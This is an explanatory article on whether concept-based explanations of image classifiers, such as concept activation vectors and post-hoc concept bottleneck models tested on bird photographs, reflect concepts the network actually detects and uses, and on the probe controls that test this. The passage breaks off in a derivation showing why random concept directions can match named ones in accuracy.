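# Whether concept-based explanations rest on concepts a network has, and how to test it

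## How a network's features are turned into named concepts

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field concerned with giving people reasons for a machine-learning model's output. Older methods for image classifiers mostly produce heatmaps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output. A concept-based method explains the output in words. For the label "American redstart", it names attributes that a birdwatcher would use, such as a black throat or a pointed wing, and gives each one a number for how much it counted. A large part of the method's appeal is that dermatologists and radiologists work with similar attributes, such as a blue-whitish veil over a mole or a bone spur in a knee.

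A standard image classifier learns only from pictures and class names, so no part of it comes labelled with a concept such as "throat". Someone has to attach concept names after training or build them in during training, and this can go wrong in more than one way.

### From an image to a feature vector

An image enters a convolutional neural network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath them at each position, and adds up the products. Negative sums usually become zero. Each filter produces a new grid, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's grids, which get coarser through the network. Late filters therefore respond to combinations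 of simpler patterns over larger patches of the image.

Each filter in the last of these layers produces its own output grid, called a feature map, and each filter's slot in the layer is called a channel. Many classifiers then average each feature map over the image, which leaves one number per channel. These averages form the image's feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that recurs in the bird experiments, has 512 channels at this point, so each photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. A final layer has one weight per channel for each class. For each class, it multiplies the averages by their weights and adds the results, then outputs the class with the highest total.

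A toy network makes the arithmetic visible. It has two channels, each a two-by-two grid, and for one photograph of a bird the feature maps are

$$E_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Channel 1 is active only in the top left corner and channel 2 only along the bottom. Each channel's map averages 1, so the feature vector is (1, 1). The final layer separates two species, with weights (1, 2) for species A and (−1, −2) for species B. Species A scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and species B scores −3, so the network outputs A.

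Averaging discards position. If the 4 in the first map moved to the bottom right corner, the feature vector would still be (1, 1) and every number computed from it would stay the same. The maps before averaging keep the layout, so a concept map (a heatmap for a single concept) has to be computed from them.

### A concept as a direction in feature space

The standard way to attach a word to a network's activations comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). To define "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the trained network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The vector perpendicular to it,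 pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector (CAV). The network does not change, and the example images need not come from its training data. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

In the toy network, let "red crown" have the vector (1, −0.5) and "white throat" the vector (−1, 0.2). A vector like (1, −0.5) would result if photographs of red-crowned birds tended to have high values in channel 1 and somewhat low ones in channel 2. To get a concept score for an image, one multiplies its feature vector by the concept vector, entry by entry, and adds:

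- red crown: 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5
- white throat: (−1) × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.8

These scores can be used to compare images. Of two images, the one with the higher red-crown score lies further along the red-crown direction. A score alone does not show whether a concept is present, because it uses only the linear classifier's direction and leaves out its offset. The classifier's boundary need not pass through the origin, so a score of zero does not necessarily mark the border between "has a red crown" and "has none", and −0.8 does not mean that the throat is some other colour.

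Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a vector, so the existence of a vector doesn't show that it stands for anything. They guard against this by repeating the fit, typically 500 times, against different random images and keeping only concepts whose results are consistent. A vector that passes may still represent something related to the concept rather than the concept itself, because the classifier uses any difference that separates the two sets of images. When they sorted photographs of stripes by closeness to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the vector had a lot to do with suits.

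### Building the concepts in: concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts a class using only named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into one number per concept and f predicts the class from those numbers. In practice, they resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and add a penalty during training whenever a unit disagrees with the human label for its concept.

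They compared three ways to train the two halves, f and g. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels and trains g separately. Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once, using a weighted sum of the class error and the concept error, so g's outputs can depart a little from the concept labels if that helps predict the class. On bird photographs, the joint model misclassified 19.9 per cent of the test images, compared with 17.5 per cent for a standard network and about 24 per cent for each of the other two models.

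In return, a user can intervene. If the model has scored "bone spur" high on an X-ray and the radiologist can see that the spur is an artefact, she can overwrite the score and see how the predicted severity changes. Bottleneck models also predict concepts more accurately than linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network after training. On the bird labels, Koh and colleagues measured an average concept error of about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models and 9 per cent for the linear classifiers. They took this as a reason to train directly on the concepts when it is known in advance which ones practitioners use.

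The price is annotation. Every training image needs a label for every concept, and few real datasets have them.

### Adding the concepts afterwards: post-hoc CBMs

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) removes most of that burden by combining the two ideas. The method starts from an already trained network and leaves its weights unchanged.

First comes a list of concepts, from an expert or some other source. For each concept they take 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, compute the feature vectors, and fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. Its normal is the concept vector $c_j$. Next, they project each image's feature vector f(x) onto every concept vector:

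$$u_j(x) = \frac{\langle f(x),\, c_j \rangle}{\lVert c_j \rVert^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of products from the toy example, and the denominator is the squared length of the concept vector. Dividing by that squared length would make the toy scores 0.4 and −0.77. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025), which tested post-hoc CBMs on birds, omits the denominator. The toy example does the same, so its scores are 0.5 and −0.8. For any one concept, the division rescales every image's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the images.

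The last step is a new final classifier, which receives the concept scores only. The score of class k is

$$s_k(x) = \sum_j \theta_{jk}\, u_j(x) + b_k,$$

where $\theta_{jk}$ is the weight of concept j for class k and $b_k$ is a constant. These weights and constants are all that this step trains. A penalty on the size of the weights, almost entirely on their absolute values, pushes many of them to zero, so that each class rests on a fairly short list of concepts.

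The product $\theta_{jk} u_j(x)$ is the concept's contribution to the class score, and ranking the contributions gives an explanation for a single image. Suppose the weights for species A in the toy network are 2 for red crown and −1 for white throat, with no constant. The contributions are then 2 × 0.5 = 1 and (−1) × (−0.8) = 0.8, and the class score is 1.8. The explanation lists "red crown" first and "white throat" second. But white throat contributes positively only because the image scores low on it and its weight is negative, and a list of names alone doesn't show this.

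Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that on bird species the post-hoc CBM reached 58.8 per cent accuracy, against 61.2 per cent for the underlying network, and that an ordinary CBM needed about 20 times as many concept annotations to match the post-hoc CBM. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, where accuracy fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent. They attribute this drop to a list of concepts too poor for the task. To reduce the loss, they propose a hybrid with a second linear classifier, which works on the raw feature vector and adds its output to the class score. The hybrid recovered most of the lost accuracy (reaching 68.0 per cent on CIFAR-100), but the extra term bypasses the concepts, and they concede that the concepts' net effect may then differ from what the weights suggest.

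Researchers can also obtain concept vectors without example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took some from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space, using the vector for the word "stripes" as the concept vector for stripes. Later variants automate more of the process. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts candidate concepts from the network's own features and uses multimodal language models to summarise and score them.

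### The birds and their labels

Most of the evidence on whether such explanations are true comes from CUB, a dataset that Wah, Branson and colleagues compiled from Flickr photographs (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). It has 11,788 images of 200 bird species, with about 60 images for most species. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 5,994 images for training and 5,794 for testing. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, on which many networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

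CUB suits the question because people annotated what each bird looks like and where its parts are. Crowdworkers answered 28 questions about every image, such as which of 15 colours the belly is, which yields 312 yes-or-no attributes. They also marked 15 body parts, with five workers clicking on each part, and the dataset records the median of their clicks and whether the part is visible. Aysel and colleagues use 12 parts and do not explain the difference, but Hugging Face's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* mentions a "right eye" and a "left wing", and merging left and right for eyes, wings and legs would reduce the 15 parts to 12.

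The concept experiments use 112 of the 312 attributes, following Koh and colleagues. Each original label came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, and workers disagreed over near-synonyms; one would call a belly red and another rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photograph. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote. Most of the remaining 112 are about colour.

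These 112 labels are therefore class-level, meaning that every training photograph of a species has the same set. Koh and colleagues call this an approximation that is mostly true of the dataset, with exceptions where a part is hidden or where the sexes or age groups differ. In the American redstart, for example, the adult male is black with orange patches, while the female is grey and olive with a pale throat. If the majority vote is for a black throat, every redstart in the training set is labeled black-throated, including the females and any male whose throat is behind a leaf. For their CUB experiments, but not their others, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the concept examples from CUB's own training images, so labels of this kind shape the concept vectors and affect where in the image a concept is read.

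### Four claims in one explanation

Suppose that a post-hoc CBM names a photograph "American redstart" and gives "black throat" as a reason. A reader will take that as a single statement, but it bundles four:

1. The concept is detectable. From the features of new images one can tell whether a throat is black, better than suitable controls allow.
2. The concept is used. The class score depends on it.
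3. The concept is present in the image. The annotation marks this bird's throat as black.
4. The concept is read from the right place. The score comes from the throat.

A concept can contribute to a model's prediction even when it is absent from the image. When Aysel and colleagues rebuilt the post-hoc concept bottleneck model and ran it on a photograph of an American redstart, "white throat" made the largest contribution, although the bird in the picture has a black throat. "Black throat" came fourth. Their concept existence metric counts errors of this kind. White throats may still be detectable, since the concept's vector might sort most photographs correctly and fail on this one.

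The remaining cases are hypothetical, but none requires unusual conditions. The redstart's legs are dark. If plumage is enough to tell the species apart, the features may contain no information about leg colour, and a "black leg" vector would then sort new photographs no better than a random one. The support vector machine would still return that vector, and the final classifier could put a weight on it. The concept would then be present in the image and used in the class score, but not detectable.

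A concept can also be present and detectable but go unused. The male redstart's back is as black as its throat, so once "black back" has a large weight, the penalty may set the weight of "black throat" to zero. A post-hoc CBM can also use a concept that the original network does not, because the two have different final layers. In the toy example, both output species A, and red crown is the post-hoc CBM's leading reason. Yet red crown plays no part in the original network's output. Shifting the feature vector along the red-crown direction (1, −0.5) does not change that network's score for A, since 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, or its score for B. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the concept weights may not reflect causal effects.

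A concept can be detectable, used and true of the bird even though its score comes from the wrong part of the image. For example, the score for "black throat" might come mainly from channels that respond to the black head and back. The explanation would look correct, but editing the photograph to make the throat white would hardly change the score. A heatmap can also peak in the right place for a concept that the bird does not have, as when the heatmap for "white throat" peaks exactly on the redstart's black throat.

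## What it means for a concept to be detectable in feature space

A concept is detectable at a layer of a network if a simple classifier, using only that layer's feature vectors, predicts the concept on new images better than suitable controls do. Researchers call such a classifier a probe, and the linear classifiers that yield concept vectors are one example.

In symbols, let $A$ be the probe's score on images that played no part in fitting it, and let $A_1, \dots, A_m$ be the scores of the controls on the same images. The concept is detectable if

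$$A - \max_i A_i > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ allows for the variation between repeated fits. Almost all of the difficulty lies in choosing the controls, because a probe can do well for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

A concept vector should at least be tested on images it wasn't fitted to. A post-hoc CBM fits each vector to 100 images, and ResNet-18's feature space has 512 dimensions. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a hyperplane can generally separate the points under any labelling, even a random one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that all 148 concepts tested were perfectly separable on their training images.

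### The base rate

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test photographs show a bird with dark eyes. A classifier that ignores the photograph and always answers "present" is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90 per cent, even though it gets all of the other 100 wrong. A probe with 90 per cent accuracy may be doing the same, so that accuracy alone is no evidence that the features carry any information about eyes.

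Balanced accuracy makes the problem visible. It averages the share of correct answers among the images with the concept and the share among those without it. Here that is (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. One can also rescale the accuracy so that zero means chance:

$$a' = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a_o - a_c}{1 - a_c}\right),$$

where $a_o$ is the observed accuracy and $a_c$ the accuracy expected by chance. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses a correction of this kind, equivalent to a statistic called Cohen's kappa, to compare tasks that have two possible answers with tasks that have five. For the dark eyes, $a_c$ has to be 0.9, which makes $a'$ zero. Anyone who entered 0.5, on the grounds that there are two possible answers, would get 0.8 for a classifier that ignores the picture.

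Many studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so random scoring gives an AUC of 50 per cent whatever the base rate.

### Random labels

A probe can beat the base rate without detecting the concept, if the features reveal something else that determines the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language model, computes for each word in a sentence. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 tags, and each word kept its tag wherever it occurred. A probe can only get these tags right by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

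A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the larger one could have reached its score almost entirely by memorising words.

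For birds, one can assign random labels to species instead of words, by tossing a coin for each of CUB's 200 species and giving every photograph of that species the result. A network trained to tell species apart tends to place them in different parts of feature space, so a probe could well predict these meaningless labels on new photographs. If it predicts them about as well as it predicts "black throat", its success with black throats may come only from recognising the species. CUB is especially prone to this problem because its class-level labels, like the coin tosses, give one answer per species.

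A way round it is to test the probe on species that were absent from its training images. No probe can predict a coin toss for a species of which it has had no examples, whereas one that responds to black throats should still work. If the labels differ between individual birds, one can also shuffle the real labels among the photographs of each species. The shuffle keeps each species' share of black throats but destroys the link with the individual bird. To do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, a probe has to tell a black-throated male redstart from a pale-throated female. With class-level labels this control is impossible, since all redstarts have the same label and shuffling changes nothing. (Shuffling across the whole dataset is a weaker control, because it breaks the link with the species too. It mainly shows how widely chance results scatter.)

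*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both kinds of control to language models. Its probes classify a model's internal states as successes or failures, and the success rate varies with a state's position in the chain of reasoning. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes score higher than the shuffled control, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other (a perfect AUC is 1).

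*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for looking too little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, and the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. This objection would matter for image-level bird labels, which vary within a species, but much less for class-level labels, which do not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the random labels, so that only the probe can be responsible for predicting them. The assumption fails for birds, because the features of a species classifier contain the species, and the species determines the label. A high score on coin-toss labels therefore doesn't show whether the probe is too powerful or the features are rich in information about species. In either case, an equally high score on "black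 throat" is poor evidence for the concept.

### An untrained network

Random filters followed by averaging could preserve much of the darkness in a photograph of a black bird, so a probe might detect "black back" even in a network that has learned nothing. One can check by fitting the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the probe does equally well there, the concept can still be read from the features, but the result reflects the pictures more than what the network learned. This control matters especially for CUB, since most of its 112 concepts are about colour.

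Probe accuracy can also understate what training adds to a network. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a version in which the part that adds context to the word vectors was untrained. Linear probes reached 96.6 per cent on the trained layer and 96.3 per cent on the untrained one. But selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe on the untrained layer relied much more on word identity. They also cite earlier experiments by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained networks did much better than untrained ones when the probe had fewer examples to learn from.

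The same check casts doubt on interpretations of features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature will have a recognizable meaning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) fitted them to language models with random weights. Automated scores for how well a verbal explanation fits a feature were close to those for trained models. The paper suggests that the input data may already have the sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves, or that the random network may itself add to that structure. Without a comparison to a random network, a good score is weak evidence that training produced the features.

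### Vectors from random images

Even random images yield a vector, so the last control measures how well such a meaningless vector does. One draws two sets of random images, treats one as the "concept", fits a vector in the usual way, and repeats this many times. The result is usually a stricter baseline than a vector of random numbers, because the fitted vector follows differences between real images.

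In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) normally fit 30 vectors for each concept, using the same positive images and a different random set of negatives each time. They compare the TCAV scores of these vectors with those of vectors fitted to pairs of random sets. The TCAV score, a measure from Kim and colleagues, is the share of a class's images whose class score rises when their activations are nudged along the vector. If a t-test finds a difference between the mean TCAV scores at a significance level of 0.01, they treat the concept as meaningful. This tests whether the class score responds to the vector. To test for detectability, one would instead compare how accurately the concept vectors and the vectors fitted to random sets classify new images.

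### Probes on ordinary networks

In a 2020 comparison by Koh and colleagues, linear probes on ordinary networks performed poorly compared with bottleneck models. But the probe's 9.3 per cent error on the bird images is hard to interpret, because only about one label in ten was "present" on average. A probe that always predicted "absent" would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

The F1 score is more informative. It combines the share of a probe's "present" answers that are right with the share of present concepts that it finds, and it is zero for a probe that always answers "absent". The linear probe scored 0.77 and the bottleneck models 0.92. So the features did carry information about the concepts. (The trivial error may also be higher than 10 per cent. If the F1 score pools all the labels, a score of 0.77 together with an error of 9.3 per cent is possible only if at least 16 per cent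 of the labels are "present".)

On knee X-rays, the concepts are grades, such as the severity of a bone spur. Koh and colleagues rescaled them so that always predicting the average would give a typical error of about 1. The probe had an error of 0.68 and a correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' grades, so it accounted for roughly half of the variance. The bottleneck models had an error of about 0.53 and a correlation of 0.84, accounting for roughly 70 per cent. Probes did no better on a self-explaining neural network, a design meant to be easier to interpret.

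The comparison favours the bottleneck models, because the concept labels shaped their whole network, while training the probe changed only the probe's own weights. Koh and colleagues tried several layers for the knee data but only one for the bird data, and they report no controls with random labels or untrained networks. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that ordinary networks lack the concepts. They also call high concept accuracy necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a network after training, because even with a good probe, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes.

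Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that concepts were typically harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. An explanation such as "It is a bathroom because there is a toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet first. The researchers fitted linear probes to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and measured average precision, which is high when the images with the concept come at the top of the probe's ranking, normalising it to the same base rate for concepts and classes. On Broden, a collection of images labelled for objects, parts, colours and textures, the median concept scored 7.6 per cent and the median scene class 37.5 per cent. On CUB, the medians were 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species.

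In the bathroom example, the scene scored 43.3 per cent, the toilet 39.9, the shower 18.8 and the bathtub 11.1. Some concepts were easier to learn than their scene, such as cows (63.7), which were much easier than pastures (19.2). But for each of the ten scenes examined, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself.

The bird figure looks worse than it is, partly because the base rate was 1 in 200, so a random ranking would score about 0.5 per cent. Even a probe that detected every bird with the concept and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the others would be right about 9 per cent of the birds it flagged. The bird concepts were also tested on features from a network trained on ImageNet, and the F1 score of 0.77 that Koh and colleagues measured suggests that features from a network trained on birds work better. Ramaswamy and colleagues' argument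 is stronger for scenes, where they also tried features from a scene-trained network and found no significant difference. A network could still recognise a scene by combining several weak cues, but if it detects bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, bathtubs are unlikely to be its main evidence for a bathroom.

### What else a concept vector encodes

With photographs, nobody knows for certain which concepts a network uses. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a synthetic dataset whose standard images each contain four simple objects. Each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures (solid, spotted or striped), and varies in size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". Because each image has several objects, a network can't find a striped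 triangle by checking for stripes anywhere in the image. A small convolutional network reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on validation images. Nicolson and colleagues argue that a network this accurate must represent the defining concepts and use them correctly, so we know what a true explanation would be.

Nicolson and colleagues also varied how often concepts occurred together in their dataset. In one version every combination was equally likely, in another only triangles could be red, and in a third red and triangle always occurred together. They measured the cosine similarity of the vectors for "red" and "triangle", which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. It showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the vectors were nearly as similar as repeated fits of a single concept. The researchers call this entanglement. Vectors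 for colours that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so the vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green".

Entanglement can distort an explanation. In the version where only triangles can be red, the class "striped triangles" had a high TCAV score for red, although colour has no bearing on the class. The network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably doesn't use red and that the overlap between the vectors produced the score. But correct classifications don't rule out the use of red. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so the network could count red as extra evidence for a triangle without making mistakes.

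A vector is also specific to its layer. Let $f$ be the computation that turns the activations $a$ of one layer into those of a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector $v_1$ in the earlier layer and $v_2$ in the later one consistent if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every input. They prove that this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with period $v_1$, which is unlikely in a real network. The common step of setting negative sums to zero already breaks it. Subtract 1 from a sum of 3 and the output falls by 1. Subtract 1 from a sum of 0.5 and the output falls by only 0.5, and from a sum of −2 it doesn't fall at all. No single $v_2$ matches all of these changes.

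A concept can be easy to detect in two layers and still appear to have opposite effects in them. On Elements, probes for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer used, but the vector for "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next. Layers split evenly for only 5.5 per cent of the scores on Elements and 2.1 per cent on ImageNet, but they disagreed considerably for 23 and 14 per cent respectively. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors in several layers.

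Position can enter a vector as well, if the layer still has its grid. The vector then has separate entries for each place on the grid. When Nicolson and colleagues used example images with red objects only on the left, the entries for the right-hand side were close to zero, so the vector stood for "red on the left". This can't happen with averaged features, which have no positions. (Whether the score for a throat comes from the throat is a different question, and it arises for averaged features too.)

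In their medical example, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and fitted vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random images as negatives, the probes were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. With images that lacked the feature as negatives, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but the vector for regular vascular structures resembled the one for irregular structures more than any other. They suspect this is because the two shared their negatives. If so, both vectors may partly represent the presence of any vascular structure. They concluded that neither set of vectors could support an explanation. Someone who had skipped the test for detectability would have had no warning of this, because the TCAV scores looked sensible throughout: the irregular features counted towards malignancy, many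 scores agreed across layers, and the choice of negatives made little visible difference.

### Hard cases for the definition

Some concepts are decodable only through another concept that usually accompanies them. Suppose that 500 test images show a triangle and 500 a square, and that 450 of the triangles and 50 of the squares are red. A probe for "triangle" that responds only to red classifies 900 of the 1,000 images correctly. The base rate is 50 per cent, and shuffled labels or random image sets would also give about 50 per cent, so the probe easily passes those controls. But it is wrong on all 100 images that show a red square or a triangle that isn't red.

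Holding the companion concept, here colour, constant exposes this problem. Among the red images, the probe always answers "triangle". Its accuracy is still 90 per cent, because 450 of the 500 are triangles, but its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent. By the definition above, this probe doesn't show that triangles are detectable. If red and triangles appear only together, as in the most extreme version of Elements, no test on those images can tell which of the two a probe detects. Real concepts are partly correlated. For example, the parts of a bird often share a colour. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) also caution in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that, because the analyst trains the probe separately from the network, the probe may pick up a correlation that plays no part in the network's output.

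Other concepts need a non-linear classifier. For example, a concept might be present when exactly one of a network's two channels is active. The feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the concept, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't. No straight line separates the two pairs, but a probe with a hidden layer can separate them. The features contain the concept, but a post-hoc CBM can't use it because the model computes each concept score by projecting the features onto a single direction. For explanations built from concept vectors, "detectable" therefore has to mean detectable by a linear probe.

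If larger probes were allowed, more concepts would count as detectable, but detecting one would be weaker evidence about the network, since a powerful enough probe can learn any task from features that preserve the input. When Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent accuracy and a simpler one reached 89.0. The larger probe may have found structure that the simpler one could not express, but its accuracy doesn't establish that, because it also reached 93.0 per cent on the random control. Hewitt and Liang also noticed that larger probes tended to mislabel names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural. They guess that the probe itself was combining two cues, the final "s" and the fact that the word is a name.

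The last difficulty is that two very different vectors can detect the same concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with concept labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They used a simple method that predicts the classifier's output from concept labels. For a hockey arena, the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. A second method, which names individual neurons, gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons they compared. For example, it named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

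They then fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts in each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 92.0 per cent on ADE20k and 88.1 per cent on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity below 0.1. The two vectors for "rock", for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.02. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04.

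Two vectors can detect the same concept even if they are at right angles. For example, if two channels both become active whenever a rock is in view, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each detect rocks. Alternatively, each vector may work only on the collection that produced it. The AUC figures can't exclude that, because they measure each vector on that same collection. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) found something similar when it compared concept directions with a baseline of random image pairs. In networks trained on class labels, a concept had a consistent direction within one kind of image, but only some concepts kept that direction across different kinds. In CLIP models, the direction almost always carried over.

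Even with a single set of examples, the best direction for a concept depends on what it is used for. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses two directions for each concept in a language model. The first, used to trace causes, is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, chosen on the grounds that it has more influence on the model's output. The second, used to measure accuracy, corrects the first for the way the activations vary together.

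So a concept can be detectable without having a unique direction, and the choice of direction affects the explanation. In the toy case, an image with the feature vector (2, 0.5) has a "rock" score of 2 with one vector and 0.5 with the other. Depending on which vector the analyst fit, "rock" could come first in the explanation or well down the list.

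## Whether correct predictions show that the concepts are real and used

Papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) usually lead with class accuracy, and high accuracy looks like evidence for the concepts. The final classifier of a post-hoc CBM receives only concept scores, yet it names the right species for most photographs. The argument is that the scores must therefore contain whatever separates one species from another, and since they stand for throats, bellies and beaks, the model must have recognised those parts.

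Accurate predictions show that the concept scores, taken together, carry information about the class. That could be true even if none of the scores measured the attribute it is named after, so accuracy alone doesn't show that they do. Similarly, a barcode identifies a product even though none of its stripes represents the product's colour or weight.

### Accurate models that resist editing

In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested three claims by Yuksekgonul and colleagues: that post-hoc CBMs keep the original model's performance, that they need no labelled concept dataset, and that a user can correct the whole model by editing its concept weights. Their results generally supported the first two claims but not the third.

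The third claim is the most relevant to whether the concepts mean what their names say, because editing helps only if a concept's weight has the effect its name suggests. The test used MetaShift, a photograph collection, and a spurious concept, one that appears with a class in the training images but not in the test images. Removing (pruning) that concept from the classifier should raise accuracy on the test images, but accuracy rose only from 86.37 to 86.39 per cent. In a user study, people chose which concepts to prune, and accuracy fell from 82.2 to 73.3 per cent. It fell slightly less when concepts were pruned at random (to 74.1 per cent) or by a greedy algorithm (to 74.7 per cent).

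If the names described the scores well, people should have done better than random choice. But they may have failed for other reasons. For example, when several concept scores carry the same information, deleting one may change little even if its name is right.

A model with more meaningful concepts can also be less accurate. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, 2025) re-examined a bottleneck model that finds its concepts before naming them. Many of its active neurons did not match the concepts assigned to them. Users found the concepts in a modified version easier to interpret, but that version was slightly less accurate.

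### Random concepts

A more direct check uses concepts that cannot mean anything. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) built post-hoc CBMs with random concept vectors. They drew every entry of each vector from a normal distribution, scaled the vector to length 1 and froze it. They then trained the final linear classifier as usual, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. They repeated this with increasing numbers of random vectors on CUB, Elements, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For comparison, they trained post-hoc CBMs with real concept names, taking the vectors either from Broden's labelled images or from labels produced by other models.

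The accuracies appear only as curves, without a table, but the pattern is the same on all four datasets. Accuracy rises with the number of random concepts and approaches that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with named concepts do only marginally better than models of the same size with random concepts. Midavaine and colleagues had already found that models with random concepts can reach high accuracy.

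Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the original feature vector from the scores for the random concepts. Its error fell steadily as they added more of these concepts, so the scores increasingly re-encoded the whole feature vector, which the final classifier could then use.

This experiment shows that accuracy can't be used to distinguish meaningful concepts from meaningless ones. The named concepts may still have been meaningful, since even perfect concept vectors might beat random ones by only a little. An accuracy figure is more informative when compared with the accuracy of an equal number of random vectors, for the same reason that a probe needs a control with random labels.

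### Why random directions are enough

Suppose that a network's feature vectors have $d$ entries but vary in only $m$ independent ways. They then lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, and one can write each feature vector as

$$a = Uz,$$

where $z$ holds $m$ numbers and the $m$ columns of $U$ span the subspace. Now take $K$ random directions as the rows of a matrix $P$. The concept scores are

$$c = Pa = (PU)z.$$

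$PU$ has $K$ rows and $m$ columns. If $K$ is at least $m$ and the entries of $P$ come from a normal distribution, the columns of $PU$ are linearly independent with probability 1. One can then solve for $z$ and rebuild the features:

$$z = (PU)^{+}c, \qquad a = U(PU)^{+}c.$$

If the original network computes its class scores as $Wa$, a new classifier made of a single linear layer with the fixed weights $WU(PU)^{+}$ computes exactly the same scores from the random concepts. Here $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which for a matrix $M$ with independent columns is $(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top$.

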